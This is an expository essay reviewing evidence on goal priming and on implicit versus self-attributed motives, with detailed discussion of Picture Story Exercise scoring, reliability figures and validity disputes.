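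If priming effects are strong in some settings and absent in others, they should sometimes appear across many independent laboratories, and the results should vary more than chance alone would make them. In Mac Giolla and colleagues' review, the results hardly varied more than chance would predict, so a defender of the context explanation has to say that all 52 replications happened to lack the right conditions. The suggestion that replicators lack the flair of the original experimenters, which Mac Giolla and colleagues trace to Roy Baumeister, has a similar problem, because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications and it would be odd if none of them had any flair.

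Stroebe objects, more convincingly, that a failed replication refutes only a particular prediction and not the theory behind it. Goals could become automatic even if a photograph of a runner had no effect. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this about any single failure, but reply that independent teams have now tested 35 different findings and replicated none of them. These 35 were not a random sample, so we can't infer that every priming effect is false. But the burden of proof seems to have moved to those who believe in the effects, and they need successful replications by people who were not involved in the original work.

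### Behaviour, goals and awareness

Even if we accepted the average of 0.37, it would support only the unsurprising claim that incidental cues sometimes affect behaviour. People buy a snack because they saw it advertised, and wash their hands because a sign reminded them to. Schimmack points out on his blog that influence by cues people notice is uncontroversial. The controversial claims are that such cues work by activating goals, and that people are unaware of those goals.

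The best meta-analytic evidence for goals is that priming seems to depend on whether people value what the cue suggests, as it did in Hart and Albarracín's studies. Dai and colleagues report that in Weingarten's data, the average effect was 0.33 when researchers neither changed the goal's value nor selected participants by how much they valued it, but −0.06 when the goal had lower value, for example because researchers had chosen participants who cared little about it. Weingarten and colleagues also found that priming appeared weaker when people had already had a chance to satisfy the goal, which fits Bargh's argument that goals, unlike concepts, can be satisfied.

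Dai and colleagues' own analysis gives less support to a goal-based account of priming. Low value did weaken the effects of cues that named a behaviour or goal, and even seemed to reverse them. But only eight of the 862 effects came from experiments that lowered a goal's value or chose people who didn't value it, and one of the sources was Hart and Albarracín's work on people with low achievement motivation. Raising a goal's value did not make priming reliably stronger. Making the goal easier to reach, or letting people satisfy it beforehand, did not change the effects of cues that named a goal any differently from those of other cues, although a goal-based account might predict a difference. The evidence for goals therefore comes mainly from a few results testing one of several predictions, in a literature where small studies tend to exaggerate effects.

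Dai and colleagues suggest that low goal value may weaken priming because people who don't value a behaviour deliberately control it. In their introduction, they say that a disincentive may lead people to "consciously control and suppress" what they do. If so, low value reduces the effect because people know what they are being drawn to do and decide against it. The result would still suggest that motivation matters, but it would count against the idea that the whole process happens outside awareness.

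Most of the studies were not designed to show that people lacked awareness. In Dai and colleagues' collection, 84 per cent of the effects came from cues that people could consciously perceive. Only 38 per cent came from studies with a funnelled debriefing, and for the rest Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to tell whether participants had guessed the purpose. They think guessing was unlikely because priming is subtle, but subtlety is part of what the experiments are supposed to establish, so it can't be assumed.

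The effect was almost the same size with a funnelled debriefing (0.37) as without one (0.36). Researchers who use this procedure usually exclude participants who worked out the hypothesis, so the similarity suggests that the effects do not depend on those participants. It doesn't show that the remaining participants had an unconscious goal, because researchers usually ask only about the cue's influence.

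The 136 effects from subliminal cues are more relevant. They averaged 0.41, slightly but not significantly more than the effects from visible cues, which is hard to explain if conscious compliance produces most priming effects. But this average may be inflated in the same way as the average for visible cues, and it is evidence of priming by unseen cues only if the original researchers showed that people couldn't see them. Even a hidden cue can lead to a desire that the person notices, as the masked smiles seem to have done for thirsty students.

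The case for unawareness is even weaker in the workplace studies. An employee whose manager hands her a sheet with a picture of a woman winning a race may well guess why the picture is there. Guy Itzchakov and Latham have reported evidence that such pictures work partly by leading employees to set themselves higher goals. If so, an employee can probably say what her goal is, even if she doesn't know that the picture raised it.

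## Picture stories and questionnaires as measures of two kinds of motive

Hart and Albarracín's results suggest that the same cue affects people differently depending on what they already care about. Testing this requires a way to measure what people care about. The American psychologist David McClelland distrusted the obvious method, which is to ask them. According to Schultheiss and Brunstein's *Introduction* (2010), he traced his doubts to his youth, when he noticed that the values people professed in church on Sundays had little to do with how they behaved the rest of the week.

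In the late 1940s, McClelland and his graduate student John Atkinson wanted to measure hunger without asking people how hungry they were. A colleague suggested the Thematic Apperception Test, which Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray had introduced in 1935 for use with individual clients. The client tells a story about each of several ambiguous pictures, most of which show social situations, and the clinician looks for the client's own needs in what the characters do and feel.

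Atkinson and McClelland kept the stories but replaced the clinician's judgement with an experiment. They showed pictures that suggested food to people who had not eaten for 16 hours and to people who had just had breakfast. The hungry people wrote about going without food and about ways of getting it, and the others did not. The researchers soon switched from studying hunger to studying the need to achieve, which they thought mattered more for success in life, and published *The Achievement Motive* with two colleagues in 1953.

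### Deriving the scoring rules

The hunger study became the model for later work. To find out how a motive affects the stories people write, researchers arouse it in one group but not in another, then ask both groups to write stories about pictures. They add a theme to the coding manual if it is more common in the aroused group's stories and coders can agree on when it is present.

Schultheiss and Köllner (2021), in *Implicit motives*, describe how researchers aroused several motives to see how people's stories changed. For achievement, McClelland's team had some people succeed, fail or do both before they wrote. For power, David Winter compared the stories of people who had heard charismatic speeches with those of people who had heard travel reports. For intimacy, Dan McAdams compared stories written at a party or during initiation into a fraternity or sorority with stories written in a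 classroom. Atkinson (1953) put more direct pressure on people to achieve. The experimenter made it clear that he was timing them, walked about as if checking how well they were doing, and remarked that some were taking a lot of time.

Researchers then apply the manual to people whose motives they have not tried to arouse. If someone writes like the aroused group anyway, the researchers infer that the motive is always strong in her. This inference is the weakest step, because people can have other reasons for writing about a subject. For example, someone who has just eaten may write about food because she works in a restaurant.

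The speeches also raise a problem familiar from priming. After hearing a stirring leader, a person may write about leaders because the subject is on her mind, without wanting any more influence than before. The hunger study is less open to this objection because going without breakfast doesn't expose anyone to words about food. *An implicit motive perspective on competence* (Schultheiss and Brunstein, 2005) reports another experiment that is less open to it, in which Bäumler (1975) gave people a drug that increases dopamine activity, a drug that reduces it, or a placebo. The first group's stories contained the most imagery about hoping to succeed, and the second group's contained the least. A drug doesn't present people with a subject to write about, though it might change their stories just by making them livelier.

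None of these experiments shows that a motive is unconscious. People who haven't eaten for 16 hours know they are hungry, and people who have just failed at something usually know they would like to do better. McClelland suspected from the start that people had motives they didn't know about, but Schultheiss and Köllner say the evidence accumulated only later, as a by-product of other research. It came from comparing people's stories with what they said about themselves.

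### From picture to score

In 1989, McClelland and his colleagues began calling their version of the test the Picture Story Exercise (PSE). Schultheiss and Pang (2007), in *Measuring implicit motives*, explain how to carry it out:

1. The researcher shows a picture for 10 to 15 seconds and then removes it. Most sessions use between four and eight pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger or two women working in a laboratory.
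2. The person has about five minutes to write a story about the picture. The instructions ask what led up to the scene, how it will turn out, and what the people in it think, feel and wish for.
3. Trained coders, who know nothing about the writer, record each motive that the characters show.
4. The researcher adds up the scores for each motive across all the stories.
5. The researcher corrects the totals for the length of the stories.

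A good picture suggests a motive without leading everyone to write about it. Nearly everyone who sees one boxer punching another writes about a fight, so that picture can't distinguish people with a strong power motive from the rest. A picture of a boxer staring into space works better, because one person writes about a knockout while another writes that he is looking forward to an evening with his girlfriend. Researchers also avoid calling the exercise a test and keep any stopwatch out of sight, because pressure from the experimenter can distort the scores.

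Many researchers now use a coding system that Winter published in 1994, which Pang and Schultheiss summarise in *Assessing Implicit Motives in U.S. College Students*. A coder scores achievement when a character shows concern with a standard of excellence, for example by winning, doing something unique or being upset at failure. The coder scores power when a character shows concern with having an impact on others, for example by persuading, controlling or impressing them. The coder scores affiliation when a character shows concern with making, keeping or repairing friendly relationships, or is sad when one breaks down.

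Suppose Ruth looks at the captain and writes, "He sat up all night with the charts, determined to make the fastest crossing anyone had ever made." A coder would score this for achievement, but not for power or affiliation, since the captain isn't trying to affect anybody or get closer to them. If Ruth had written only that he sat up all night with the charts, the coder should score nothing. Someone can work hard without caring about excellence, and Schultheiss and Pang advise coders not to score doubtful cases.

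Ruth writes about the laboratory picture: "She talked the director into paying for new equipment, but she was miserable about her quarrel with Anna and wrote to make peace." This sentence scores for power because the woman persuades the director, and for affiliation because she is unhappy about the quarrel and tries to end it. It doesn't score for achievement, even though the scene is a laboratory and she gets what she wants.

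The 1953 coding system is more detailed than Winter's. The coder first decides whether a story is about achievement. If it is, the coder adds points for features such as a stated wish to succeed, an obstacle, someone who helps, and a character's feelings about the result. Winter's system has no such extra points, but a coder can use it to score all three motives in one reading.

The correction for length is necessary because people who write more have more chances to mention a motive. Pang and Schultheiss found that the length of students' stories had a correlation of 0.44 with their power scores and 0.23 with their achievement scores. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is zero when two measures have no tendency to rise or fall together.) The simplest correction gives the number of images per thousand words:

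corrected score = images × 1,000 / words.

If Ruth has 6 achievement images in 750 words, her score is 8 images per 1,000 words. Daniel has 5 images in 500 words, so his score is 10. Researchers can also work out how many images people in the same study typically produce at a given length, and score each person by how far they are above or below that number.

An experienced coder takes two to five minutes to code a story, so coding six stories from each of 80 people takes 16 to 40 hours. A questionnaire is much quicker. The Personality Research Form, which many researchers use for comparison, has 16 true-or-false statements for each motive, such as "I don't mind working while others are having fun."

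### The theory of two kinds of motive

Psychologists designed questionnaires like this to measure the same motives as the stories, but the two sets of scores hardly agree. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) reports an average correlation of 0.13. For years, researchers argued about which measure was right. In 1989, McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger proposed that both were, because the stories measured what they called implicit motives while the questionnaires measured self-attributed motives.

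In their 2005 chapter, Schultheiss and Brunstein describe how implicit and self-attributed motives are supposed to differ. An implicit motive begins with pleasure. A child struggles with a puzzle, solves it and is delighted, perhaps partly because a parent is delighted too. After enough of these experiences, difficult tasks attract and energize her, even if she has never put any of this into words. A self-attributed motive comes mainly from what the people around her value. It can also come from observing herself, as when she keeps getting top marks and concludes that she must be ambitious.

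Schultheiss and Köllner describe some evidence that the stories reflect early experience. In a study McClelland and Pilon published in 1983, adults with high power scores tended to have had parents who were permissive about aggression and sexual behaviour when their children were five. Adults with high affiliation scores tended to have had parents who praised them a lot but mothers who responded less to their crying. These findings fit the theory, but parents and children share genes, and a warm or tolerant parent may differ from other parents in many ways the researchers did not measure.

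According to the 1989 theory, implicit motives respond to incentives in the activity itself, such as the pleasure of mastering something hard, while self-attributed motives respond to social demands, such as an instruction to do well or news of how others have done. In the theory, implicit motives influence what people do spontaneously over long periods, which McClelland and colleagues called operant behaviour. Self-attributed motives influence respondent behaviour, which includes answers to direct questions and choices in situations where it is clear what is expected.

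If this is right, Ruth might have applied to the charity because she thinks of herself as someone who wants to do good, but might stay late most evenings because she enjoys hard problems. A questionnaire would reveal the first motive, and her stories would reveal the second. Schultheiss and Brunstein say that implicit motives supply most of the energy for behaviour and self-attributed motives direct it. Thrash and Elliot (2002) draw a less sharp distinction. They describe both kinds as energising and directing behaviour, which is why both deserve to be called motives.

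Schultheiss and Brunstein also reject one part of the theory, that implicit motives produce only spontaneous behaviour, because the PSE itself measures how people react to a stimulus. They suggest instead that implicit motives should affect how people perform, for instance how fast they work, while self-attributed motives should affect what they judge and decide.

### Whether the two measures predict different things

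Evidence for this kind of division goes back to 1955, when Richard deCharms, McClelland and two colleagues gave people both measures and two tasks. People with high achievement scores on the stories solved more anagrams, but were no more likely to describe another person in terms of achievement. People who said they valued achievement were more likely to describe another person that way, but did not solve more anagrams.

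In 1992, William Spangler published a meta-analysis of 105 studies of the achievement motive. He sorted the outcomes into operant ones, such as income and success at work, and respondent ones, such as school grades, and found these average correlations:

| | Operant outcomes | Respondent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Picture stories | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Questionnaires | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The theory predicts that the stories should be much better than the questionnaires at predicting operant behaviour, and the questionnaires much better at predicting respondent behaviour. Each measure does slightly better on the kind of behaviour it is supposed to predict, but the stories outperform the questionnaires on both. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2010) greatly overstate the contrast when they describe the stories as strongly predicting operant but not respondent behaviour, and the questionnaires as doing the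 reverse.

All four correlations are also small. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means that about 57 per cent of people in the top half for story scores are also in the top half for the outcome, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

Spangler's other results were mixed. The stories predicted behaviour better when the task itself offered a suitable challenge, as the theory predicts. Questionnaires should also have predicted behaviour better when there were social incentives to achieve, but they did not. The averages may also hide a real difference, because Spangler's categories are rough. Income, for example, depends partly on years of spontaneous effort and partly on deliberate choices about which jobs to take.

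An experiment can separate effort from choice more clearly. In a study by Brunstein and Hoyer (2002), which Schultheiss and Brunstein describe, 88 students completed both measures and then did a task that involved reacting as quickly as possible to things on a screen. Between rounds, they saw two graphs, one comparing their performance with their own earlier performance and the other comparing it with other people's. The researchers made each graph appear to rise or fall independently of the other. After six rounds, the students could continue or switch to a task unrelated to achievement.

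Story scores predicted how fast students reacted, but not whether they decided to carry on. The effect on speed depended on how students' performance seemed to compare with their own past performance, not with other people's. Among students whose performance seemed to be falling, those with higher story scores reacted faster (a correlation of −0.33 with reaction time). Among students who seemed to be improving, those with higher story scores reacted more slowly (0.27). Questionnaire scores did not predict speed. They predicted the decision to carry on, but only among students who seemed to be falling behind other people (0.46).

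This is better support for the theory than Spangler's averages, because the theory predicted which measure would go with which kind of feedback and which outcome. But if half the students received each kind of feedback, a correlation of −0.33 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to nearly −0.6. Given the failed replications in priming research, it would be good to see the full pattern replicated in much larger samples, by researchers with no stake in the test.

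Brunstein and Maier (2005) continued this work in *Implicit and self-attributed motives to achieve*. According to Schultheiss and Köllner's summary of their findings, people with a strong implicit achievement motive make a serious effort only when they get feedback, and try harder only if the feedback suggests that the task is challenging. They want to know how they are doing but have little interest in how they compare with others.

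Ruth works late when Daniel's bar is taller than hers, but she can't learn from his bar whether she is improving. If an implicit achievement motive drove her, she should pay more attention to her own bar from last month. Her rivalry looks more like a self-attributed wish to excel, or perhaps a power motive. Winter's manual counts winning and competition as signs of achievement, which is a little awkward for the theory because the people who score highest are supposed not to care much about beating anyone.

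Brunstein and Hoyer's result could also have an explanation unrelated to awareness. Achievement questionnaires often include statements about comparison with other people, such as one in the Personality Research Form about not being satisfied until one is the best in one's field. The questionnaires may therefore identify people who like to win, while the stories may identify people who like to master things, and both groups could be conscious of what they like.

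The theory's claims about long-term behaviour need evidence from outside the laboratory. McClelland reported in 1985 that when researchers paged people at random moments, those with higher affiliation scores were more often talking to someone. In 1982, he and Richard Boyatzis reported that managers at the American telephone company AT&T who had high power scores on the stories were more successful 8 and 16 years after they were hired.

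This result is fairly impressive because the managers wrote their stories years before the promotions and could not have tailored them to fit. But the link between power and success depended on other things, including how often the managers used words such as "not", which researchers treat as a sign of self-restraint. The more such conditions researchers can consider, the more likely they are to find a pattern by chance. McClelland and Boyatzis also thought that a strong affiliation motive held managers back, whereas Schultheiss and Köllner cite newer studies in which it seems to help. Jobs may have changed, in which case researchers cannot predict who will be promoted from a story score alone.

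The AT&T result also doesn't show that the managers were unaware of their motives, since a manager who wants to run the company often knows it. To show that the stories revealed motives the managers didn't know they had, researchers would have to find that the stories predicted their careers better than the managers' own accounts of their ambitions did.

### When the two kinds of motive conflict

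If people have two largely separate sets of motives, the two can conflict, which psychologists call motive incongruence. Daniel might agree with every questionnaire statement about achievement, because his parents admired hard work and he does too, yet fill his stories with friends making up after quarrels. He might then accept a promotion that involves working alone on large applications, do the job well and wonder why he doesn't enjoy it.

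Incongruence in this sense must be common if the measures are right. With a correlation of 0.13, about 46 per cent of people in the top half on one measure will be in the bottom half on the other. But many of them may have no real conflict, because anyone can score in the wrong half if her stories that day were untypical of her or she answered the questionnaire carelessly.

Brunstein, Schultheiss and Grässmann (1998) tested whether incongruence between people's implicit motives, scored from picture stories, and the goals they pursued in daily life affects how they feel. People with a strong implicit motive reported more satisfaction when they fulfilled it than people with a weak one did. So if Daniel's stories are a good guide, an evening with colleagues should please him more than a successful application, whatever he says about ambition.

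This study suggests that the stories measure something that matters to people's well-being, but it doesn't show that incongruence makes people unhappy. The researchers could not assign motives, and someone who is already feeling low may both choose unsuitable goals and enjoy her successes less. A person can also take less pleasure in one kind of success without her life as a whole going worse.

Schultheiss and Brunstein argue in their 2005 chapter that people can learn to bring the two kinds of motive into line, an ability they call motivational competence. Some of their earlier experiments suggest that imagining a goal can help. When they only told people to pursue a goal that involved influencing others, people's power scores did not predict how committed they were or how well they did. The scores predicted both when people had first spent time imagining themselves pursuing the goal. Schultheiss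 and Pang take this to mean that implicit motives respond more readily to experience, real or imagined, than to words.

If imagining a goal makes people with a strong power motive more committed to it, they may be able to feel that it appeals to them. People also felt the satisfaction that Brunstein and colleagues measured, which is why they could report it. Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, cite a finding that people's implicit motives are related to which emotional experiences they remember. On this evidence, people at least sometimes feel the desires that make up their implicit motives. Daniel may feel a pull towards company every time someone suggests lunch, and enjoy it every time he goes, without noticing that company is what he cares about most.

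## Disputes over the reliability and validity of picture-story tests

Suppose Ruth writes six stories on Monday and gets a high score for achievement. Before drawing conclusions about her motives, we would want to know whether she would have scored about the same with a different coder, with different pictures or on a different day. Psychologists call a score reliable to the extent that it does not depend on these conditions. Scores on the Picture Story Exercise agree well across coders, fairly well across days and poorly across pictures.

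### Coders, pictures and days

Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008), in *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, checked all of this with one group of people. Ninety students at the University of Michigan wrote stories about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. At the second session the instructions said that they could tell the same story as before or a different one, because people who feel obliged to invent something new get less stable scores. Two trained coders then scored every story independently, using Winter's system. A value of 1 would be perfect in each row of this table:

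| | Power | Achievement | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between coders (first session, second session) | 0.86, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.87 |
| Internal consistency across pictures (first, second) | 0.38, 0.43 | −0.02, 0.26 | 0.20, 0.43 |
| Stability of total score over two weeks | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

*Motive Perception at First Impressions* (Bassler, Dufner and Denissen, 2023) reports typical levels of agreement between coders, at 0.93 for affiliation, 0.85 for achievement and 0.70 for power. These figures show that people trained on the same manual apply it in much the same way, but not that the resulting scores measure a motive, since two people could also agree on how many animals appear in each story.

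Computers can now score the stories too. August Nilsson and colleagues trained language models on more than 80,000 sentences that human coders had scored. On stories held back from the training, the models' scores for each person agreed with the human scores at between 0.85 and 0.89. When new coders re-examined sentences on which the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, they agreed with the models about 85 per cent of the time. Scheffer, Klöppe and colleagues (2025), in *Using dynamic item response theory and machine learning*, applied similar methods to a related picture test, the Operant Motive Test. Automated scoring could save researchers a great deal of time, but coders were never the main source of error, and faster scoring cannot make Ruth's stories any more typical of her.

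Scores are moderately stable over time. An earlier meta-analysis by Schultheiss and Pang found average retest correlations of 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. We would therefore expect a correlation between 0.50 and 0.60 after two weeks. The 2008 results for power and achievement were lower, perhaps because the eight pictures were better at eliciting stories about affiliation.

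Internal consistency is the controversial figure. It depends on how many pictures there are and on how strongly people's scores on one picture correlate with their scores on another. In its simplest form, the usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of pictures and r is the average correlation between two of them. With six pictures and an average correlation of 0.10,

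α = 6 × 0.10 / (1 + 5 × 0.10) = 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.40.

Psychologists usually hope for a reliability of at least 0.70 or 0.80. If scores on different pictures correlated at 0.10, a researcher would need 36 pictures to reach 0.80, which would take three hours at five minutes a story.

In the 2008 study, story length had an internal consistency of 0.97 in the first session and 0.93 in the second. Someone who writes a long story about the ship's captain will almost certainly write a long one about the boxer, but if she writes about achievement in one story, we can predict very little about whether she will in the other.

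### Entwisle's criticism

In 1972 Doris Entwisle attacked story measures of the achievement motive as unreliable. According to Gruber and Kreuzpointner's *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, she found that internal consistency "rarely exceeds .30 to .40", though she listed some results well outside that range. In classical test theory, each score is a true value plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from differences in their true values. Entwisle argued that a test is unlikely to predict anything if most of that variation is error.

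Low reliability is a smaller problem than critics claim, because a noisy test can still predict outcomes, though only weakly. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with another measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.40 therefore allows correlations of up to 0.63, far higher than the 0.22 that Spangler found between story scores and outcomes such as income.

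Her criticism is stronger when someone wants to describe a single person. With a reliability of 0.40, the margin of error around Ruth's score is about one and a half standard deviations in each direction, so she could score well above average and still have a below-average motive. The criticism also matters for the small studies in this literature, because noise further reduces their already low statistical power.

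### Does a motive weaken when someone expresses it?

Atkinson replied that we should expect low consistency from a motive. Just as eating reduces hunger, writing about a triumph may reduce a person's need to write about another. If so, the person's next story will contain less achievement, the need will build up again, and the scores will alternately fall and rise. Atkinson reported such a pattern in 1950. He and David Birch later turned the idea into a mathematical theory, and in 1977 he and two colleagues used it to simulate people whose stories were inconsistent even though their motives were perfectly stable.

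The simulations show that this could happen, and in 1982 David Reuman looked for evidence that it does. He reasoned that people whose scores swing widely from story to story are going through several cycles during the test, so their totals should be more informative. He gave 61 male students four pictures and some arithmetic problems. Among those with widely varying scores, internal consistency was −1.23, but story scores correlated at 0.62 with the number of problems attempted. Among those with steadier scores, internal consistency was 0.42 and the correlation was only 0.20.

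To his credit, Reuman had predicted this odd result. But the groups were small, and if they were about equal in size, the difference between the two correlations was only borderline statistically significant. The negative consistency is also less remarkable than it looks, because selecting people whose scores vary from story to story lowers the group's consistency, whatever made the scores vary.

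Schultheiss and colleagues make two further objections. Atkinson and Reuman assumed that their pictures appealed equally to the achievement motive because the average scores were similar, but one person may respond to the first picture and another to the second. Schultheiss and colleagues also argue that expressing a motive may strengthen it. In 2002, Francis Tuerlinckx, Paul De Boeck and Willy Lens compared several statistical models in a very large sample and found no sign that people who had expressed a motive in one story were less likely to express it in the next.

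Jonas Lang revived Atkinson's idea in a different form in *A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression* (2014). As Runge, Lang and colleagues describe his model in *Improving the assessment of implicit motives using IRT*, motives compete with one another, and a motive weakens for a while after a person expresses it. Suppose a picture arouses all three of Ruth's motives, achievement most of all, and she writes about a record crossing. At the next picture, her achievement motive is temporarily weaker than her affiliation motive, so she writes about a reunion. Her achievement score drops, although the underlying motive has not changed.

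Lang fitted the model to stories that American adults had written in the 1950s, then used it to simulate data. In the simulated data, alpha stayed below 0.40, as it does in real studies, but the model recovered each simulated person's motives with a reliability of about 0.74.

If Lang is right, Entwisle applied the wrong formula and the old results are sounder than they look. However, the figure of 0.74 depends on people writing stories the way the model describes. The model requires a motive to weaken after it appears in a story, and Tuerlinckx and his colleagues did not find this. But the model they tested considered only whether the same motive had appeared in the previous story, and competition from other motives might hide the effect. A more convincing test would change the order of the pictures and predict which motive will appear next for each person.

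### Do people respond to particular situations?

The 2008 study defended a simpler explanation. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda had argued that personality consists largely of stable reactions to particular situations, so a person's behavior can be predictable even though it varies from one situation to another. At a summer camp, for example, one boy regularly became aggressive when other children approached him but not when a teacher told him off, and another boy did the opposite.

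Perhaps motives work similarly. Ruth may have learned to see races as a chance to excel but never thought of laboratories that way, while Daniel has learned the reverse. If so, Ruth's score on one picture won't predict her score on the next, but her score on the bicycle race picture should predict her score on the same picture two weeks later. Schultheiss and colleagues tested this by correlating each student's pattern of scores across eight pictures with their pattern two weeks later, after allowing for the length of the stories and how strongly each picture usually elicits the motive. The average correlation was 0.21 for power, 0.24 for achievement and 0.40 for affiliation. The correlations varied a lot between students. For power, one student's was 0.85 and another's was −0.34.

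People respond to particular pictures in somewhat stable ways, but their motives may not be the reason. The students had seen the pictures before and were allowed to repeat themselves, so some may have remembered their earlier stories. Someone may also write about winning whenever she sees the bicycle race because she watches a lot of cycling. Schultheiss and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people who respond to many of the pictures also see more opportunities in real life.

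This defence also creates a problem for the theory of implicit motives. McClelland saw the achievement motive as a preference for a whole class of incentives. If Ruth has a stable reaction to races, but her reaction to laboratories tells us almost nothing about it, then her total is a count of separate habits and depends on which situations the researcher happened to choose. Showing that scores are stable over time with the same pictures does not solve this problem. That would take a comparison between two different sets of pictures, which is roughly what alpha estimates.

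### Counting themes instead of pictures

Gruber and Kreuzpointner think psychologists have been calculating internal consistency from the wrong units. Psychologists usually count each picture as one item of the test, but Gruber and Kreuzpointner propose counting each theme in the coding system as an item instead. The themes in Heinz Heckhausen's system for hope of success, for instance, include a wish to succeed, steps towards success, an expectation of success, praise and pleasure. A person's score for each theme is the number of her stories that include it, and her total score does not change.

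They tried this on three sets of stories. In Heckhausen's data from 35 people, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.48 for hope of success and from −0.02 to 0.60 for fear of failure. Alpha for hope of success also rose from 0.12 to 0.52 among 113 university students and from 0.47 to 0.67 among 241 vocational school pupils. Some of the increase came from an extra point that Heckhausen's system gives to stories mainly about success or mainly about failure, but without that point, alpha for fear of failure in his data still rose from −0.05 to 0.43.

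These figures show that the themes tend to occur together, which is useful to know about a coding system, but they don't answer Entwisle's criticism. If everyone tossed a coin before each story, and wrote one with every achievement theme on heads and none on tails, their total scores would depend entirely on luck. Alpha would correctly be about zero with pictures as items, but it would be perfect with themes as items, because each person would use every theme equally often. Themes in the same story share whatever chance produced that story, so counting them separately makes chance look like consistency.

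### The gap between stories and questionnaires

Unreliability matters for one of the main claims about implicit motives, that they are largely independent of what people say about themselves. Random error weakens correlations, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose that implicit and self-attributed motives truly correlate at 0.30, that the stories have a reliability of 0.40 and that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80. A researcher would then observe

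0.30 × √(0.40 × 0.80) = 0.17.

The same calculation, run in reverse with these reliabilities, turns Köllner and Schultheiss's average correlation of 0.13 into an estimated true correlation of 0.23. Measurement error makes the two kinds of motive look more independent than they are, but it does not create the gap between them. After the correction, about 43 per cent of people in the top half on one measure would still be in the bottom half on the other, compared with 46 per cent before.

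Another possible cause is that the measures cover different things. The Personality Research Form's questions on dominance include whether someone would like to be a judge, whereas a coder looking for power also counts giving unrequested advice and making other people feel strong emotions. Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009), in *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?*, tried to remove this difference. They had 190 students write stories about eight pictures. Later in the same session, the students saw the pictures again, imagined being one of the people in each, and marked 14 statements true or false. The statements matched the themes in Winter's coding system, and one for power was "I would try to influence or persuade the other person(s)."

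The students' answers still correlated only weakly with their story scores, at 0.18 for power, 0.11 for achievement and 0.12 for affiliation. Only the correlation for power was statistically significant. Schultheiss and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of motive really are independent, since it is hard to think of a procedure more likely to make the scores correlate.

The experiment makes it unlikely that a mismatch of topics explains everything, but the new questionnaire had weaknesses. On the picture of women in a laboratory, students agreed with an average of 4.67 of the five achievement statements. Hardly anyone denies that she would do her best at a task, so the answers could not distinguish people very well. The statements were also about what students would do in the scene, so a student could answer from her idea of what a scientist or a boxer is supposed to do.

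The students had also filled in the Personality Research Form, an older questionnaire. Its affiliation score correlated at only 0.08 with the new questionnaire's, and its achievement score at only 0.14. The new questionnaire's power score correlated at 0.20 with the older one's dominance score and at 0.23 with its aggression score. Both questionnaires recorded the same people's conscious answers about what were supposed to be the same motives, yet for affiliation they agreed even less than the new questionnaire and the stories did. A low correlation between the stories and a questionnaire is therefore not enough to show that the stories measure an unconscious motive.

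### Three tests of the same motives

If the stories reveal a hidden set of motives, other tests designed to reveal them should give similar results. *Testing the convergent and discriminant validity of three implicit motive measures* (Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2015) compared three such tests. Over two online sessions, 202 students in Zurich wrote stories about six pictures for the Picture Story Exercise. For the Operant Motive Test, they chose a main character in each of 15 line drawings and answered four questions about that person in brief notes. For the Multi-Motive Grid, they marked which of several ready-made statements fitted the situation in each of 14 pictures.

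Comparing three tests in pairs on three motives gave nine correlations that should have been clearly positive. Only two were significant, at 0.14 and 0.15. For achievement, story scores correlated at 0.12 with the Operant Motive Test and −0.12 with the grid. By contrast, all nine corresponding correlations among three self-report questionnaires were significant, ranging from 0.22 to 0.46.

Noise could explain some of this. Internal consistency for achievement was 0.38 for the stories and 0.10 for the Operant Motive Test, so even if both measured the same motive, we would expect a correlation of only about 0.19. For power, however, we would expect about 0.48, and the observed correlation was 0.15.

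Schüler and colleagues, like many researchers in this field, say that internal consistency is a poor guide to the reliability of implicit tests. That defence makes the weak correlations between the tests harder to explain. If the tests are as noisy as their internal consistency suggests, they may measure the same motives, but so badly that we learn little about any one person. If they are much more reliable than that, they must be measuring different things, and at most one of them can be measuring "the" implicit achievement motive.

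To start finding out what the difference is, the researchers rescored 50 students' stories with the rules of the Operant Motive Test. The new scores correlated with the usual ones at 0.71 for achievement, 0.38 for affiliation and only 0.26 for power. So two experts reading the same stories can disagree about who has a strong power motive if they trained with different manuals. But the manuals are only part of the problem. Even with the same rules for both tests, the students' story scores correlated with their Operant Motive Test scores at just 0.08 for achievement, −0.05 for affiliation and 0.23 for power. With 50 people these figures are imprecise, but they give no sign that people express the same motives in full stories as in brief notes.

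The stories can still be useful. Schüler and colleagues list many studies in which story scores predicted behaviour, and their own study included no behaviour to predict. But those results are evidence only for the particular tests used. A result with the grid does not support a claim about the stories just because researchers call both implicit.

### Why disagreement does not show unawareness

Even if story and questionnaire scores really are independent, that would not show that people are unaware of the motives in their stories. Ruth could know what she wants and still score high on one and low on the other. She may not like to admit that she enjoys beating people. She may be thinking of her career when she answers the questionnaire and of a sailing trip when she writes the story. Or she may know how much she likes a challenge but not how that compares with other people, which is what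 her score measures.

Bertram Gawronski, Wilhelm Hofmann and Christopher Wilbur made the parallel argument about attitudes in *Are "Implicit" Attitudes Unconscious?* (2006). Psychologists often measure attitudes indirectly, for example by timing how quickly someone can sort faces from a social group together with pleasant or unpleasant words. The results often differ from what people say, and many researchers had taken this to mean that the attitudes were unconscious. Gawronski and his colleagues separated three things people might be unaware of: an attitude's origin, the attitude itself, and its effects on them. They found that people are sometimes unaware of where their attitudes came from, but this is just as true of the attitudes they report. They also found some evidence that indirectly measured attitudes can influence people without their noticing, but no evidence that people are unaware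 of the attitudes themselves.

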